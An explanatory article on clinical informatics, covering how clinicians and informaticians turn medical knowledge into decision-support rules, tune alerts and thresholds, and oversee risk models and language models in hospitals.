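# Clinical Informatics and the Role of Domain Experts in Specifying and Overseeing AI

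## Clinical informaticians and the systems they look after

Clinical informatics is the branch of medicine that deals with the computer systems clinicians use, including what those systems record, what they recommend and when they interrupt clinicians' work. A routine drug alert illustrates most of these concerns. A hospital doctor orders trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic, for a patient with a urinary infection. Before the order goes through, a box on the screen warns that the antibiotic strengthens the effect of warfarin, a blood thinner on the patient's medication list, and that the combination can cause serious bleeding. The doctor knows that the patient stopped taking warfarin a month ago and that nobody has updated the list, so the doctor clicks "override" and picks a reason from a menu.

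The decision to show such a warning usually involves several parties at different times. A company that sells drug information classes the two drugs as a dangerous pair. The maker of the hospital's software buys that information and decides how a warning of that class will look. A committee of hospital staff agrees which classes should interrupt a doctor. Someone who understands both the pharmacology and the software's settings then puts the agreement into effect. This person is often a clinical informatician (some writers prefer "informaticist"), meaning a physician, nurse or pharmacist trained to design, adjust and evaluate clinical computer systems.

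### The record and the advice inside it

The software on the doctor's screen is an electronic health record (EHR), which a hospital or clinic uses to keep patient records and place orders. Only 10 to 20 percent of US hospitals let clinicians enter orders by computer as late as 2012, when *Recommended practices for computerized clinical decision support and knowledge management* (Ash, Sittig and colleagues) reported on visits to seven American health organizations. Federal incentive payments were already raising that share, and nearly all US hospitals now allow it.

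The warning is an example of clinical decision support (CDS), which is software that gives clinicians or patients information or advice about a particular patient at the time of a decision. An alert is a CDS message that a rule or model triggers. An interruptive alert, like the one about warfarin, stops the clinician from continuing until they respond, and an override is the clinician's decision to go ahead anyway. An override can be correct, as it was here, but clinicians who see too many pointless alerts do stop reading them.

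Alerts get most of the attention, but CDS also includes reminders, note templates and order sets, which are ready-made bundles of orders for a given condition. Ash and colleagues found that many practicing clinicians did not recognize the term. They counted anything that helped them do their work as decision support, including a colleague's email. The informatics experts also defined it broadly, but then often talked about alerts. One person at a study site described getting hospital patients vaccinated by moving the task from the doctors to the nurses' protocol. So the informatician's job starts with asking whether there should be an alert.

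Three kinds of software now give this sort of advice, and the care of the patient with the urinary infection could involve all three in a single stay. The warfarin warning comes from a hand-written rule, whose conditions the computer checks. Anyone with access can read the rule and see why it fired.

A learned risk model has no such list of conditions. Its developers take the records of many past patients, mark which patients went on to suffer some outcome, such as an emergency transfer to intensive care, and fit a statistical model that converts a new patient's measurements into a probability of that outcome. People still choose the outcome and the threshold, which is the predicted risk above which the system alerts or acts.

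A language model, the technology behind chatbots, produces text. It might draft this patient's discharge letter or write the visit note from a recording of the conversation. Its developers train it on a large amount of text and then, typically, on people's judgments of its answers. A hospital can steer it further with instructions in ordinary English. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) now lists generative AI and tools that document a visit as it happens among the technologies its members bring into clinical work.

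### Objective, specification and oversight

Arguments about whether such systems behave well tend to run three things together, and the warfarin alert is simple enough to pull them apart.

The **objective** is what people built or trained a system to achieve, as the system represents it. The alert is meant to prevent bleeding caused by a second drug in patients on warfarin. The software represents that purpose only as a severity label on a pair of drug names, with no mention of bleeding. People can also disagree about the purpose. *Using a computerized provider order entry system to meet the unique prescribing needs of children* is the developers' account of one such disagreement, over a system that displayed recommended dosing ranges. Frontline staff soon expected the computer to prevent every bad decision and worried when no range appeared. The clinical advisory committee had never wanted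 the computer to do this, and was reluctant to let the ranges restrict what a clinician could order.

The **specification** is the full written or coded statement of what a system should do, for whom, when and with what exceptions. For the warfarin alert it might run like this:

- When a clinician signs an order for trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole,
- and warfarin is on the patient's active medication list,
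- and no clinician has overridden this same warning during this admission,
- interrupt the person ordering, ask for a reason and store the answer.

All of those conditions were met, and the software worked as written. The warning was still useless because having warfarin on the active medication list does not mean the patient is taking it. Medication lists were among the hardest data to keep accurate at the sites that Ash and colleagues visited. At one site, a reminder asked for a cholesterol test that the patient had already had, because the result had never reached the record.

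**Human oversight** is the arrangement by which qualified people can understand, correct and stop a system. A doctor who clicks "override" on an alert exercises a little oversight, but only over one order. The rule doesn't change, so the next doctor to see this patient on another admission will get the same alert. Changing the rule takes somebody with permission to edit it and usually a committee's approval, and only the vendor can change some parts. Stopping a system can be a blunt measure, as at one organization that Ash and colleagues visited, which had switched off all its alerts and planned to bring them back condition by condition and clinic by clinic, once a task force had reviewed the logic of each.

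An override can therefore be correct while the specification stays wrong, and a hospital can have a sound specification but nobody in a position to notice when the facts it relies on change. Informaticians work on overrides, specifications and monitoring, though they seldom have equal power over all three.

### A small profession

*Core Content for the Subspecialty of Clinical Informatics* (Gardner, Overhage and colleagues, 2009) set the boundaries of the field after a two-year process that AMIA initiated. It places clinical informaticians where three spheres overlap: the care of individual patients, the health system with its incentives and procedures, and information technology. To qualify, they must master four bodies of knowledge. The first is the fundamentals of informatics and of how health care operates. The second covers clinical decisions and the improvement of care, including probability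 theory, the accuracy of tests and the steps that turn medical knowledge into decision support. The third is health information systems, and the fourth is leading change. Under governance, the syllabus includes the difference between responsibility and authority.

The document was also part of the field's application for recognition by the American Board of Medical Specialties, the umbrella body for specialist certification in the United States, which approved clinical informatics as a subspecialty in 2011. By AMIA's count, 456 physicians earned certification through the first examination in 2013. The American Board of Preventive Medicine's *Clinical Informatics* page lists a medical license, current certification in a primary specialty and at least 24 months in an accredited fellowship as requirements, so every certified informatician is already a specialist in another field, such as pediatrics,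 pathology or internal medicine. For some years physicians could qualify through documented experience instead of a fellowship, but according to AMIA, that route closed to new applicants after 2025.

Few physicians hold the clinical informatics certificate. The American Board of Medical Specialties' *ABMS Board Certification Report 2024–2025* (2025) lists 2,739 holders through preventive medicine and 233 through pathology as of June 30, 2025. These 2,972 holders, some of them retired, are about one in 345 of the 1,025,104 certified physicians and specialists. The two boards issued 222 new certificates in 2024.

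The first fellowship opened in 2014, and there were 35 by 2018. The article *Why do intensive care units in countries without board-certified clinical informatics specialists risk falling behind in the Artificial Intelligence era?* reports more than 60. If the total is only slightly above 60, each fellowship would have to graduate between three and four fellows a year to maintain the 2024 rate without the experience route. The formal profession is less established outside the United States. The same article finds no national board certification in the United Kingdom or Canada and little in the rest of Europe. In Brazil, a professional society certifies health workers in informatics, but the medical boards do not recognize the field.

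Silverman, Steen and colleagues (2019), in *Domains, tasks, and knowledge for clinical informatics subspecialty practice*, surveyed all 1,695 physicians who then held the certificate and got 316 complete replies. Respondents spent on average 62 percent of their working time on informatics, with very wide variation, and most presumably gave much of the rest to patients, teaching or administration. Leadership took 26 percent of the informatics time, and information systems and data work took 18 percent each. About a third went to the domain that contains decision support, which includes building, evaluating and monitoring it and redesigning the care around it. That is roughly a fifth of the working week, but the true share could well be lower, because fewer than one in five physicians answered and those who did may be the more committed ones.

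Physician certification also leaves out many of the people who do the work. American nurses can certify in informatics through their own credentialing body, and pharmacists can train in it during a residency. The rule about warfarin may well be a pharmacist's work. Ash and colleagues singled out the pharmacists who relay decisions from a hospital's pharmacy and therapeutics committee, which oversees the use of medicines, to the people who develop the hospital's decision support.

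The chief medical information officer, normally a physician, holds a senior role in clinical informatics and represents clinicians in decisions about the record system. In the two freestanding clinic groups that the researchers visited, this officer told the software vendor what the clinics needed, helped the analysts who adjusted the alerts, and kept users informed.

Some clinicians build the rules themselves. Epic, the largest supplier of hospital records software in the United States, trains physicians to configure parts of its product. Among the organizations that Ash and colleagues visited, those that had written their own software employed "knowledge engineers", clinicians who were usually physicians. They got colleagues to agree on what a rule should contain and then put it into a form the computer could use.

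### Special people

A hospital could in principle do without any of these people, provided that its doctors explained themselves clearly and its programmers listened. The best-known evidence that this does not happen by itself comes from Ash, Stavri and colleagues (2003), in *Implementing computerized physician order entry*. They wanted to know what made order-entry projects succeed. They observed clinicians, ran focus groups and held formal and informal interviews, then sorted the transcripts and field notes into recurring themes. The sites included a teaching hospital in Virginia, a veterans' health system in Washington and a non-profit hospital in California, according to the scoping review *What is the extent of research on the characteristics, behaviors, and impacts of health information technology champions?*

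One theme, which the researchers named "Special People", was about people more than software. Administrative leaders provide support from above. Among clinicians there are champions, who take the lead with the technology; opinion leaders, who influence others through their clinical reputation; and curmudgeons, who are sceptical. Bridgers deal directly with the users. The later study describes them as usually having clinical training and enough technical skill to support users, or to work as the analysts who develop and modify systems. The classes overlap, and one person can be both a champion and an administrator.

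The later study, whose site visits ran from December 2007 to February 2009, shows more clearly what bridging involves. An analyst recalled technical staff saying that something clinicians had asked for "can't be done", when in fact it could and the staff had misunderstood the request. The analyst concluded that someone who knew both worlds had to stand between the two groups. Even a single word can cause confusion, since "system" may mean the circulation or the nerves to a physician but means hardware and software to a programmer. Ash and colleagues call this work translation, and found it necessary with vendors too. At two sites some of the analysts worked for the vendor, which went best when they already had experience of the organization they served.

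This research is good evidence that bridgers exist, that they do recognizable work and that people in these organizations think they could not manage without them. It cannot show that bridgers caused the success. For the later study, the researchers chose organizations with a reputation for using such systems well, and they made no comparison with hospitals that had tried to manage without bridgers. Clinical bridgers also made up 31 of the 105 people they interviewed or surveyed. The researchers were largely informaticians themselves, although they included anthropologists on the team partly to counter any resulting bias.

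Bridgers include trainers and support staff as well as clinical informaticians, but the idea helps distinguish informaticians from people in some related roles. Suppose a hospital asks a cardiologist, once, whether prescribing warfarin with a particular antibiotic should trigger a warning. The cardiologist correctly says yes, but never learns that the rule uses a medication list full of drugs that patients have stopped taking. Ash and colleagues found that even clinicians who advised regularly tended to lose enthusiasm as one piece of decision support followed another, and that some organizations had started to pay them for their time.

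An engineer who has picked up some medicine knows which list the rule reads, but is less likely to know that a doctor may stop warfarin over the telephone on a Friday afternoon and leave someone else to correct the list. A committee member can vote on whether the alert should exist, which the informatician may not be able to do, but can cast that vote without ever seeing the coded conditions. An informatician may also sit on the committee. The informatician's job is distinct because it combines working competence in both medicine and the software with a continuing duty to look after the rule once it is live. A job that requires competence in both fields is called a hybrid role.

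Hospitals are now also making clinical informaticians responsible for risk models and language models, whose behavior nobody can work out by reading a list of conditions. Do people in hybrid roles improve how deployed AI systems are specified, so that the software comes closer to doing what patients and clinicians need? Do they also improve oversight, so that somebody with the knowledge and power to act finds out when it doesn't?

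## Turning clinical knowledge into a rule a computer can run

Before software can apply medical knowledge, someone has to get it from the people who hold it and put it in a form that a builder can specify. Informaticians call this elicitation. The *Knowledge Engineering Overview* from HL7, which sets standards for exchanging health data, distinguishes elicitation from authoring, in which experts write the formal version themselves. *Human-Intensive Techniques* (Patel and Shortliffe, 2014) describes eliciting knowledge by questioning experts about their reasoning, shadowing them at work and inferring their beliefs from their behavior.

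Elicitation requires more detail than user preferences or clinical guidelines provide. A doctor who complains of too many alerts has stated a preference, but nobody can code it without finding out which alerts the doctor means and what should happen instead for the patients who trigger them. Copying out a guideline isn't enough either, because guidelines leave gaps that readers need clinical training to fill.

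### One sentence about amiodarone

Few doctors would disagree with the sentence "patients taking amiodarone should have their thyroid function checked". Amiodarone controls abnormal heart rhythms, but it contains about 37 percent iodine and can make the thyroid gland underactive or overactive. Even so, *Thyroid Monitoring and Amiodarone-Induced Thyroid Disease in Australian General Practice* followed 1,306 people who had started long-term treatment and found that 17.3 percent had no thyroid test on record over 18 months.

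It is therefore reasonable for a hospital to want a reminder. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes one at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. It suggested a thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH) test for anyone who had taken amiodarone for at least a year and had not had a TSH test in the past year. Somebody had to make many decisions to turn the sentence into that rule.

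To find patients taking amiodarone, a computer has to search the coded entries in their medication lists, so somebody must decide which codes count. Those should probably be only the codes for tablets, because amiodarone also comes as an injection, which a hospital team may give once in an emergency. Somebody must also keep the codes current. The Brigham rule later failed for new patients after the drug's internal code changed.

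The rule also has to define when "taking" amiodarone ends. If it reads only the active medication list, it stops applying on the day the doctor stops the tablets, though the drug stays in the body for months. Johansson, Landahl and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Process for Monitoring of Amiodarone Treatment*, report a half-life as long as 40 to 142 days and note that harm to the thyroid can appear after treatment stops. With a half-life of *h* days, the fraction left after *t* days is roughly 2^(−*t*/*h*). At 142 days, that leaves 41 percent of the drug after six months and 17 percent after a year.

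The builder also has to define "thyroid function". The simplest choice is TSH alone, but the clinic Johansson and colleagues studied at Sahlgrenska University Hospital in Gothenburg also measures two thyroid hormones before treatment. The builder then has to decide whether a test that was ordered but has no result counts as a check, and whether a result in a scanned letter from another hospital does.

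How often to check is a medical question, and experts disagree about it. The Brigham chose once a year. The American Thyroid Association recommends a test before treatment and then every three to six months, and a North American society of heart-rhythm specialists recommends one before treatment and then every six months. In one study that Johansson and colleagues cite, the median time to an underactive thyroid was 183 days, so half of the patients who developed the condition had it at least six months before a rule like the Brigham's could first have produced a reminder. Their doctors could still have ordered a test without one.

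Deciding which patients to exclude from a rule takes clinical judgment. *Adherence to monitoring of patients treated with amiodarone*, a nationwide study of 24,094 patients, reports that 25.2 percent had an underactive thyroid among their underlying diagnoses. Someone building a rule that reminds doctors to order thyroid tests might exclude these patients on the assumption that they get tested anyway. That would remove a quarter of the patients because of a guess about what other clinicians do. Excluding patients in hospice care is easier to justify.

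The sentence also leaves out who should act. It could be the cardiologist who started the drug, the family doctor who renews it or a nurse. In Gothenburg, secretaries pick patients from a separate amiodarone list, a nurse watches for the results and a cardiologist decides what to do. The list doesn't depend on appointments, so the clinic still summons patients who miss them. A reminder that appears only when a doctor opens the chart can't reach those patients, but it is much cheaper to run. Whoever sees the reminder also needs a way to act on it, preferably an order that is ready to sign.

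With choices made on all these points, the rule might look like this:

```
LIST amiodarone_oral = codes of every oral amiodarone product
LIST tsh_result      = codes of every laboratory test that reports TSH

WHEN a prescriber in cardiology or primary care
     opens the chart during an outpatient visit

IF   (a drug in amiodarone_oral is on the active medication list
      OR left that list less than 12 months ago)
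AND  the latest tsh_result is over 6 months old, or there is none
AND  no TSH order is waiting for a result
AND  the patient is not in hospice care
AND  nobody has chosen option 3 below in the last 6 months

THEN show a reminder beside the chart, without interrupting:
     "Amiodarone, current or recent. No TSH result in 6 months."
     OFFER 1. Order TSH (order already filled in)
           2. Tested elsewhere: enter date and value,
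              and store them as a tsh_result
           3. Not appropriate: give a reason
```

This version drops the Brigham's requirement that the patient has taken the drug for a year, so it also covers the first test. A patient who starts amiodarone with no recent TSH result triggers the reminder at the next visit. The recommendations above don't specify the 12 months after stopping or the six months without reminders after option 3. A cardiologist and an endocrinologist would have to settle those periods with whoever builds the rule.

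### From guideline to code

HL7's *"Levels" of Knowledge Representation Framing* divides this process into four layers, adapting a framework that Boxwala and colleagues published in 2011. *Data in Diabetic Foot Care* identifies who normally writes each layer.

| Layer | Usual author | The thyroid reminder at this layer |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative | Guideline developer | The recommendation in prose, with its evidence |
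| Semi-structured | Clinical expert | A decision table of patients, test, interval and exceptions |
| Structured | Knowledge engineer | Standard drug and laboratory codes, with logic that a computer can interpret |
| Executable | Local implementer | The same logic tied to one hospital's codes, clinics and screens |

Hospitals can share the first three layers widely but can share very little of the fourth. *A Mobile Clinical Decision Support Tool for Pediatric Cardiovascular Risk-Reduction* explains that the executable version contains local codes, details of local services and peculiarities of how people use the local system. HL7 treats the layers as a continuum, and the division of labor is looser in practice than in the table, but the table shows where a rule's meaning can change. The clinical expert who chooses "every six months" at the second layer may never see the code list at the fourth,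 and the person who maintains the list may not know what the expert meant, but a clinical informatician can read both layers.

Much of the trouble starts with the guideline's wording. *A model of ambiguity and vagueness in clinical practice guideline recommendations* (Codish and Shiffman, 2005) separates ambiguity, where a phrase has more than one distinct reading, from vagueness, where its boundaries are unclear. Phrases such as "if clinically appropriate" and "or sooner if necessary" are vague, and a critic cited in *Developing clinical practice guidelines* calls them "weasel words". Human readers struggle with them too. The same article reports that Dutch general practitioners followed vague recommendations 35 percent of the time and clear ones 67 percent. Some of that gap may exist because simple care is easier both to describe and to carry out.

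A drug warning can be clear enough for a doctor but useless to a programmer, so *Comprehensibility of Contraindications in German, UK and US Summaries of Product Characteristics* rated official warnings separately for clarity to prescribers and codability. "Impaired renal function" counts as unclear because it has no cut-off, and "liver disease" because it includes many conditions that pose no particular risk with the drug in question.

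Shiffman and colleagues have tried to fix the problem while guidelines are being written. Healthcare Innovation's *Translating Clinical Guidelines into Decision Support Rules* describes their templates, in which guideline developers specify who should do what, to whom, under what circumstances, with what level of obligation, how, and why. The amiodarone sentence leaves out who should act, how, and why.

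Guideline authors sometimes use a vague word like "infrequent" because no study has established a number. *The Guideline Language and Format Instrument (GLAFI)* (Gupta and Kastner, 2021) gives an example about how often certain people with type 2 diabetes should test their own blood sugar. It replaces "infrequent" with "once- or twice-weekly" and adds a note that the evidence was insufficient and the frequency came from consensus. A programmer has to pick a number even when there is no evidence for one. Unless somebody carries that note through every layer between the guideline and the code, a committee's best guess will look the same in the code as the result of a trial.

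### MYCIN and the bottleneck

The difficulty is about as old as medical AI. In the 1970s, Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that used several hundred if-then rules to identify the likely bacteria behind serious infections and recommend antibiotics. One rule was, roughly, that if the patient has bacteria in the blood with no known source, the sample came from a normally sterile site, and the suspected point of entry is the gut, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that the organism is *Bacteroides*.

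The physicians on the project had to supply the rule's certainty, 0.7, as well as its conditions. MYCIN worked backward from a possible conclusion, looked for rules that would support it and prompted the user for the facts those rules needed. When two rules supported the same organism, it combined their certainties. Certainties of 0.7 and 0.4 gave 0.7 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.7), or 0.82.

In a 1979 evaluation on ten meningitis cases, outside specialists rated MYCIN's treatment choices acceptable 65 percent of the time, slightly more often than those of any Stanford physician in the comparison. But hospitals never used it in routine care. Its builders could reuse the reasoning software for other subjects, but for each one they had to collect new knowledge in long sessions between experts and programmers. Edward Feigenbaum, a leader of this research at Stanford, called knowledge acquisition the bottleneck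 in building such systems.

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe, who spent years observing the knowledge engineers who built such systems, thought their interviews had more basic problems than slowness. She and Bruce Buchanan, who had helped to build MYCIN, reported pitfalls in the engineers' interviewing technique and underlying assumptions in *Knowledge acquisition for expert systems* (Forsythe and Buchanan, 1989). In later essays, Forsythe argued that the engineers assumed experts were conscious of what they knew and could recite it, so they recorded what experts said and missed what experts did. They also often let one expert stand for a whole field and treated local ways of working as universal.

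Orders from the Gothenburg clinic show roughly how far doctors' practice can differ from their stated rule. The clinic's guideline called for blood tests three and six months after starting amiodarone, then every six months unless the cardiologist decided otherwise. Johansson and colleagues compared 390 of the cardiologists' orders with the output of an algorithm that recommended six months whenever the results were normal. The algorithm recommended six months in 281 cases, while the cardiologists ordered it in 38. The cardiologists most often ordered tests at three or four months, which together made up 58 percent of their orders. An interviewer who asked these doctors for their rule and wrote down "every six months" would have recorded the guideline rather than their usual practice.

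Forsythe's criticism doesn't settle which of the two a builder should encode. The cardiologists may have had good reasons that the blood results don't show. The researchers guess that the cardiologists were tired and cautious, but admit they have no evidence for this. Watching experts work reveals the discrepancy, and then somebody has to ask the reason for it.

### Panels and surveys

Builders who don't want to rely on a single expert usually convene several. In *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*, Phansalkar, Desai and colleagues (2013) looked for ways to decide which pairs of drugs should trigger an alert that interrupts the prescriber. They extracted candidate criteria from 20 years of published research, with at least three people reviewing each article. They then presented the criteria to a panel of 15 people from university hospitals,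 companies that sell drug information, organizations that maintain their own drug rules, and bodies concerned with drug regulation.

The panel settled on five criteria: the severity of the harm, its probability, what the clinician would have to do about it, the patient's particular circumstances, and the quality of the evidence. These criteria include 24 finer points, such as dose, timing and the order in which the patient takes the drugs. A severity label on a pair of drug names, like the one behind the warfarin warning, covers only part of this.

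In discussion, panelists also raised considerations that a pharmacology table would leave out. One argued that an interaction should count as more severe when an easy alternative exists, because the prescriber then has less reason to accept any risk. By that reasoning, the warning about warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole should rank higher for a simple urinary infection, which other antibiotics can usually treat, than for an infection with few treatments.

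The panel gave the greatest weight to the combination of patient and drug characteristics, but the drug-information companies replied that rules based on it would be difficult and expensive to write. For example, if an interaction matters only in renal failure, a company needs one definition of renal failure, and clinicians have several. The panelists suggested putting such details in the text of the alert for now, which leaves the doctor to decide whether the alert applies. They also acknowledged that local experts often disagree about which interactions are critical, depending on their specialty and role.

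The people who will see the alerts know things that a panel may not, but a hospital may ask them too late. *A Late Attempt to Involve End Users* (Baysari, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a private teaching hospital in Sydney that introduced a new record system in 2015. The hospital first consulted a core group, mainly department and unit heads, then switched on every type of medication alert available for prescribers. Soon afterward it limited the display to severe alerts. Four years after the launch, researchers sent a survey to all 1,066 doctors and 411 nurses.

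Thirty-six doctors and 60 nurses replied. Of the 33 doctors who answered the question, 30 thought there were too many alerts, and one wrote that it was so hard to prescribe without setting them off that "they don't really 'alert' me". The nurses' system gave them no alerts when they administered drugs, and 58 of the 60 wanted some. Most nurses wanted alerts at every severity level, including minor warnings, which only one doctor favored. Baysari and colleagues suspect that people who have never worked with alerts assume more are better. They suggest telling prospective users what share of their orders would trigger an alert before asking which alerts they want.

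The researchers attribute the poor response to four years of frustration and recommend consulting users before launch. The advice is sensible, but this survey provides little support for it. The researchers had no comparison with a hospital that consulted users early, and nearly two thirds of the doctors who replied worked there less than two days a week, so many of those who didn't reply may simply have had little stake in the hospital. The nurses' answers are more telling because they show that collecting preferences isn't enough to specify a rule. Nobody could write one from "all alerts, including minor ones", and the doctors' wish to remove most alerts raises the separate question of which to switch off.

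### Eye drops, tablets and a nasal spray

A rule can go wrong because of a single field, even when everyone agrees on the medical knowledge behind it. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases from several academic medical centers with different record systems. In most of them, the builder had listed drugs by ingredient without specifying the route, meaning whether the patient swallows, injects or applies them.

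Cyclosporine taken by mouth or given into a vein suppresses the immune system after a transplant, and doctors must monitor its level in the blood. Cyclosporine eye drops treat dry eyes, and very little of the drug reaches the blood. One alert still recommended monitoring for patients on the drops, and doctors overrode it with comments such as "cyclosporine is eye drops!" Timolol, a beta-blocker that comes as an eye drop for glaucoma, caused the opposite error. Beta-blockers protect people with coronary disease, so several organizations had an alert that suggested one for heart patients who weren't taking any. The software counted the eye drops as a beta-blocker, so the alert never appeared for heart patients who used them.

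Wrongly including a drug on a list can have opposite effects, depending on how the rule uses the list. If a listed drug triggers the alert, the extra entries cause false alerts. If a listed drug suppresses the alert, the extra entries block alerts that should have appeared, and users are unlikely to complain about alerts they never saw.

Adding a route to every rule wouldn't be enough. One organization had set its software to ignore duplicate drugs when their routes differed. This is appropriate for an antifungal shampoo and an antifungal tablet, but it also meant that no alert appeared when a blood thinner injection was added to a blood thinner tablet, a combination that can cause bleeding. Wright and colleagues conclude that the setting should be chosen for each drug, not for the whole record system.

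These cases partly support the argument for hybrid roles. A builder who knows both fields can see the problem but still has to check for it, and people with informatics training very probably built some of the faulty lists.

### Can experts state what they want?

All of this work assumes that experts can say what a system should do. The Gothenburg cardiologists' habits and the disagreements over testing intervals and drug pairs are evidence against that assumption. Another of the route cases is even harder, because no expert could have given the right answer when the builder needed it.

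Varenicline helps people stop smoking, and US regulators approved it as a tablet in 2006. One organization had a rule that prompted doctors to offer treatment to smokers who weren't receiving any, and the rule's list of treatments identified varenicline by ingredient. In 2021 the regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. When the drug database added the spray, the list included it automatically, and the prompt stopped appearing for smokers who used the spray and had no other treatment. One of the researchers noticed only after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the spray. More careful interviews wouldn't have prevented this. Wright and colleagues recommend considering whether to restrict a list to drugs that act on the whole body, even when no other form exists yet, and arranging for a notice whenever a known drug is added with a new route of administration.

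The best answer to the other objections is to show experts a working draft instead of asking them for a finished rule. HL7 recommends testing computable guidelines on real data throughout development, and the Gothenburg project did roughly that. A nurse, a cardiologist, administrative staff and a software architect first mapped the clinic's existing routine. Their first prototype sorted blood results into green (normal, test again in six months), yellow (slightly off, test again in one month) and red (a clear side effect, send to a physician now). From April to December 2021, the team compared the prototype's output with the clinic's actual decisions and adjusted the prototype with help from two endocrinologists and a gastroenterologist. The final algorithm allows for the shifts in blood results that amiodarone normally causes, which would count as abnormal under standard reference ranges.

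Johansson and colleagues then ran this version for a year without showing its output to the treating doctors. Twelve patients developed side effects that blood tests could detect. The algorithm marked all 12 red, while the cardiologists at first responded fully to eight and only ordered repeat tests for the other four. Twelve cases are too few to establish that the algorithm is safer, as the researchers acknowledge. They also treated its output as the correct answer when they compared testing intervals, so their figures can't show that the cardiologists tested too often. The project gives better evidence about how to write such a rule. The specialists had no composite guideline to copy, and they reached a usable rule by correcting a draft against real patients.

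A weaker version of the assumption therefore holds. Experts can often recognize a wrong answer about a particular patient even when they couldn't have stated the rule that avoids it. Someone still has to choose the patients, run the draft rule on them, and change its conditions when an expert says an answer is wrong. Testing on real records also wouldn't have helped anyone anticipate the nasal spray, because records contain only what has already happened.

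Language models change how much work this takes, because they can turn a guideline sentence into code on request. In *The Missing Layer*, Kumar and Jha (2026) argue that the old bottleneck also affects the rules that govern AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Domain experts can't write formal specifications directly, and translating what they intend is slow. Instructions in ordinary English let non-specialists write the rules, but the same word can then mean different things in two sets of instructions. The evidence for the paper's remedy is so far limited to worked examples, one of them clinical, and an unfinished prototype for data processing.

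A model that drafts the amiodarone rule has to fill in every detail left open, because the code won't run without an interval or a list of drug codes. A reviewer may see tidy, working code and not realize that nobody chose the interval. The informatician's first job is to find the details the model filled in and take them to a cardiologist. The next is to run the rule in the background at the clinic for some months before any doctor sees its reminders.

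## Tuning alerts and thresholds

The amiodarone reminder could pass its background trial and still fail once doctors see it. It might appear at the end of a visit, after the patient has given blood, or go to a doctor who isn't treating the heart condition. It might come up so often that doctors close it unread. Informaticians deal with such problems by tuning, which means changing when a message appears, who receives it and how forcefully it interrupts them.

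The mildest alert is a line of text beside the chart. A box that the clinician must close is more forceful, especially if closing it requires a reason. The most forceful is a hard stop, which blocks the order. With a learned risk model, a hospital can also move the alert threshold. Hospitals mostly tune alerts to remove false alarms, but this tends to remove some true alarms too.

### Sixteen true alarms, ninety-eight false

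Suppose a hospital runs a model on 1,000 patients, and 20 of them (2 percent) have a serious infection that the staff haven't recognized. The model's sensitivity is the share of ill patients for whom it produces an alert. Its specificity is the share of patients without the illness for whom it produces none. With a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent, the results look like this:

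| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alert | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

A nurse who answers these alerts cares most about the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are true. Here it is 16 out of 114, or 14 percent, so about six in seven alerts are false. Most are false even with a specificity of 90 percent because 980 people don't have the condition and only 20 do, so 10 percent of the first group produces 98 false alerts while 80 percent of the second produces 16 true ones.

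The predictive value therefore depends on the patients as well as the model. If 10 percent of the patients were ill, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 80 true alerts and 90 false ones, and the predictive value would rise to 47 percent. A model that works tolerably in an intensive care unit can produce far too many false alarms on an ordinary ward. A hospital can't use a vendor's figures to predict which result it will get until it knows how common the illness is among its own patients.

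Hand-written rules have the same problem. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. The other alerts either concerned problems the doctors were already managing or didn't matter for that patient.

### Where to put the threshold

Raising a model's threshold removes false alarms and loses true ones. To decide whether the exchange is worth making, a hospital has to compare two quantities. Let *B* be the benefit of acting on a true case, compared with leaving it until somebody notices, and let *H* be the harm of acting needlessly. If a patient's probability of being ill is *p*, acting brings an expected benefit of *pB* and an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*H*. It is worthwhile when

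*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*

Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*H* + *B*) > *H*, so the threshold should be

*p*\* = *H* / (*H* + *B*)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of *B* to *H*. If catching one true case is worth making 19 needless responses, the threshold is 1/20, or 5 percent. If it is worth making four, the threshold is 1/5, or 20 percent.

Two hospitals might use the infection model on similar patients. In the first, a nurse already on the ward responds to each alert by repeating a few measurements, and the hospital sets *B* at 19 times *H*. In the second, a single doctor covers several wards at night and has to leave other patients to respond. Nurses there also check high-risk patients every hour, so they would soon find many of the true cases without an alert. This hospital sets *B* at four times *H*.

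Both hospitals consider a higher threshold that would lower sensitivity to 60 percent and raise specificity to 97 percent. For every 1,000 patients, the model would produce 12 true alerts and about 29 false ones. Compared with the lower threshold, each hospital would lose four true alerts and avoid 69 false ones. About 5.5 percent of the 73 patients who would no longer trigger an alert are ill. The first hospital should keep alerting for these patients, because that figure is just above its threshold of 5 percent. The second should make the change, because the figure is far below its threshold of 20 percent. Both decisions are right, and further research on the model's accuracy wouldn't lead the hospitals to the same one.

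The calculation also shows the limits of judging a model by its overall predictive value. At the lower threshold, 14 percent of all alerts were true, but among the patients whose alerts might be dropped, the figure was 5.5 percent. A committee that saw only the overall figure could keep alerts whose burden outweighed their benefit.

*H* and *B* depend partly on facts, such as how long a response takes and how much early treatment helps. But someone still has to decide how many needless checks are acceptable to avoid one missed infection, and the people burdened by the checks are often not the people who would be held responsible for the miss. A threshold is therefore partly a value judgment, and a hospital that keeps the vendor's default accepts someone else's judgment. The experts whom Phansalkar and colleagues convened took a similar view of drug interactions, agreeing that severity should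 depend mainly on the risk and benefit of giving the two drugs together.

Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, found the disagreement inside one hospital. At Brigham and Women's Hospital, they interviewed 15 clinicians who receive alerts and seven people who help approve, design or maintain them. The clinicians would tolerate false alarms for dangerous conditions but wanted fewer for everything else. A member of a governance committee described the hospital's balance as "heavy toward over alerting is better than under alerting". Some interviewees thought safety leaders didn't trust clinicians to act without a prompt. The researchers recruited four of the clinicians by emailing about 444, then the other 11 through personal invitations, so the interviews are better evidence of the reasoning behind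 each position than of how many people hold it.

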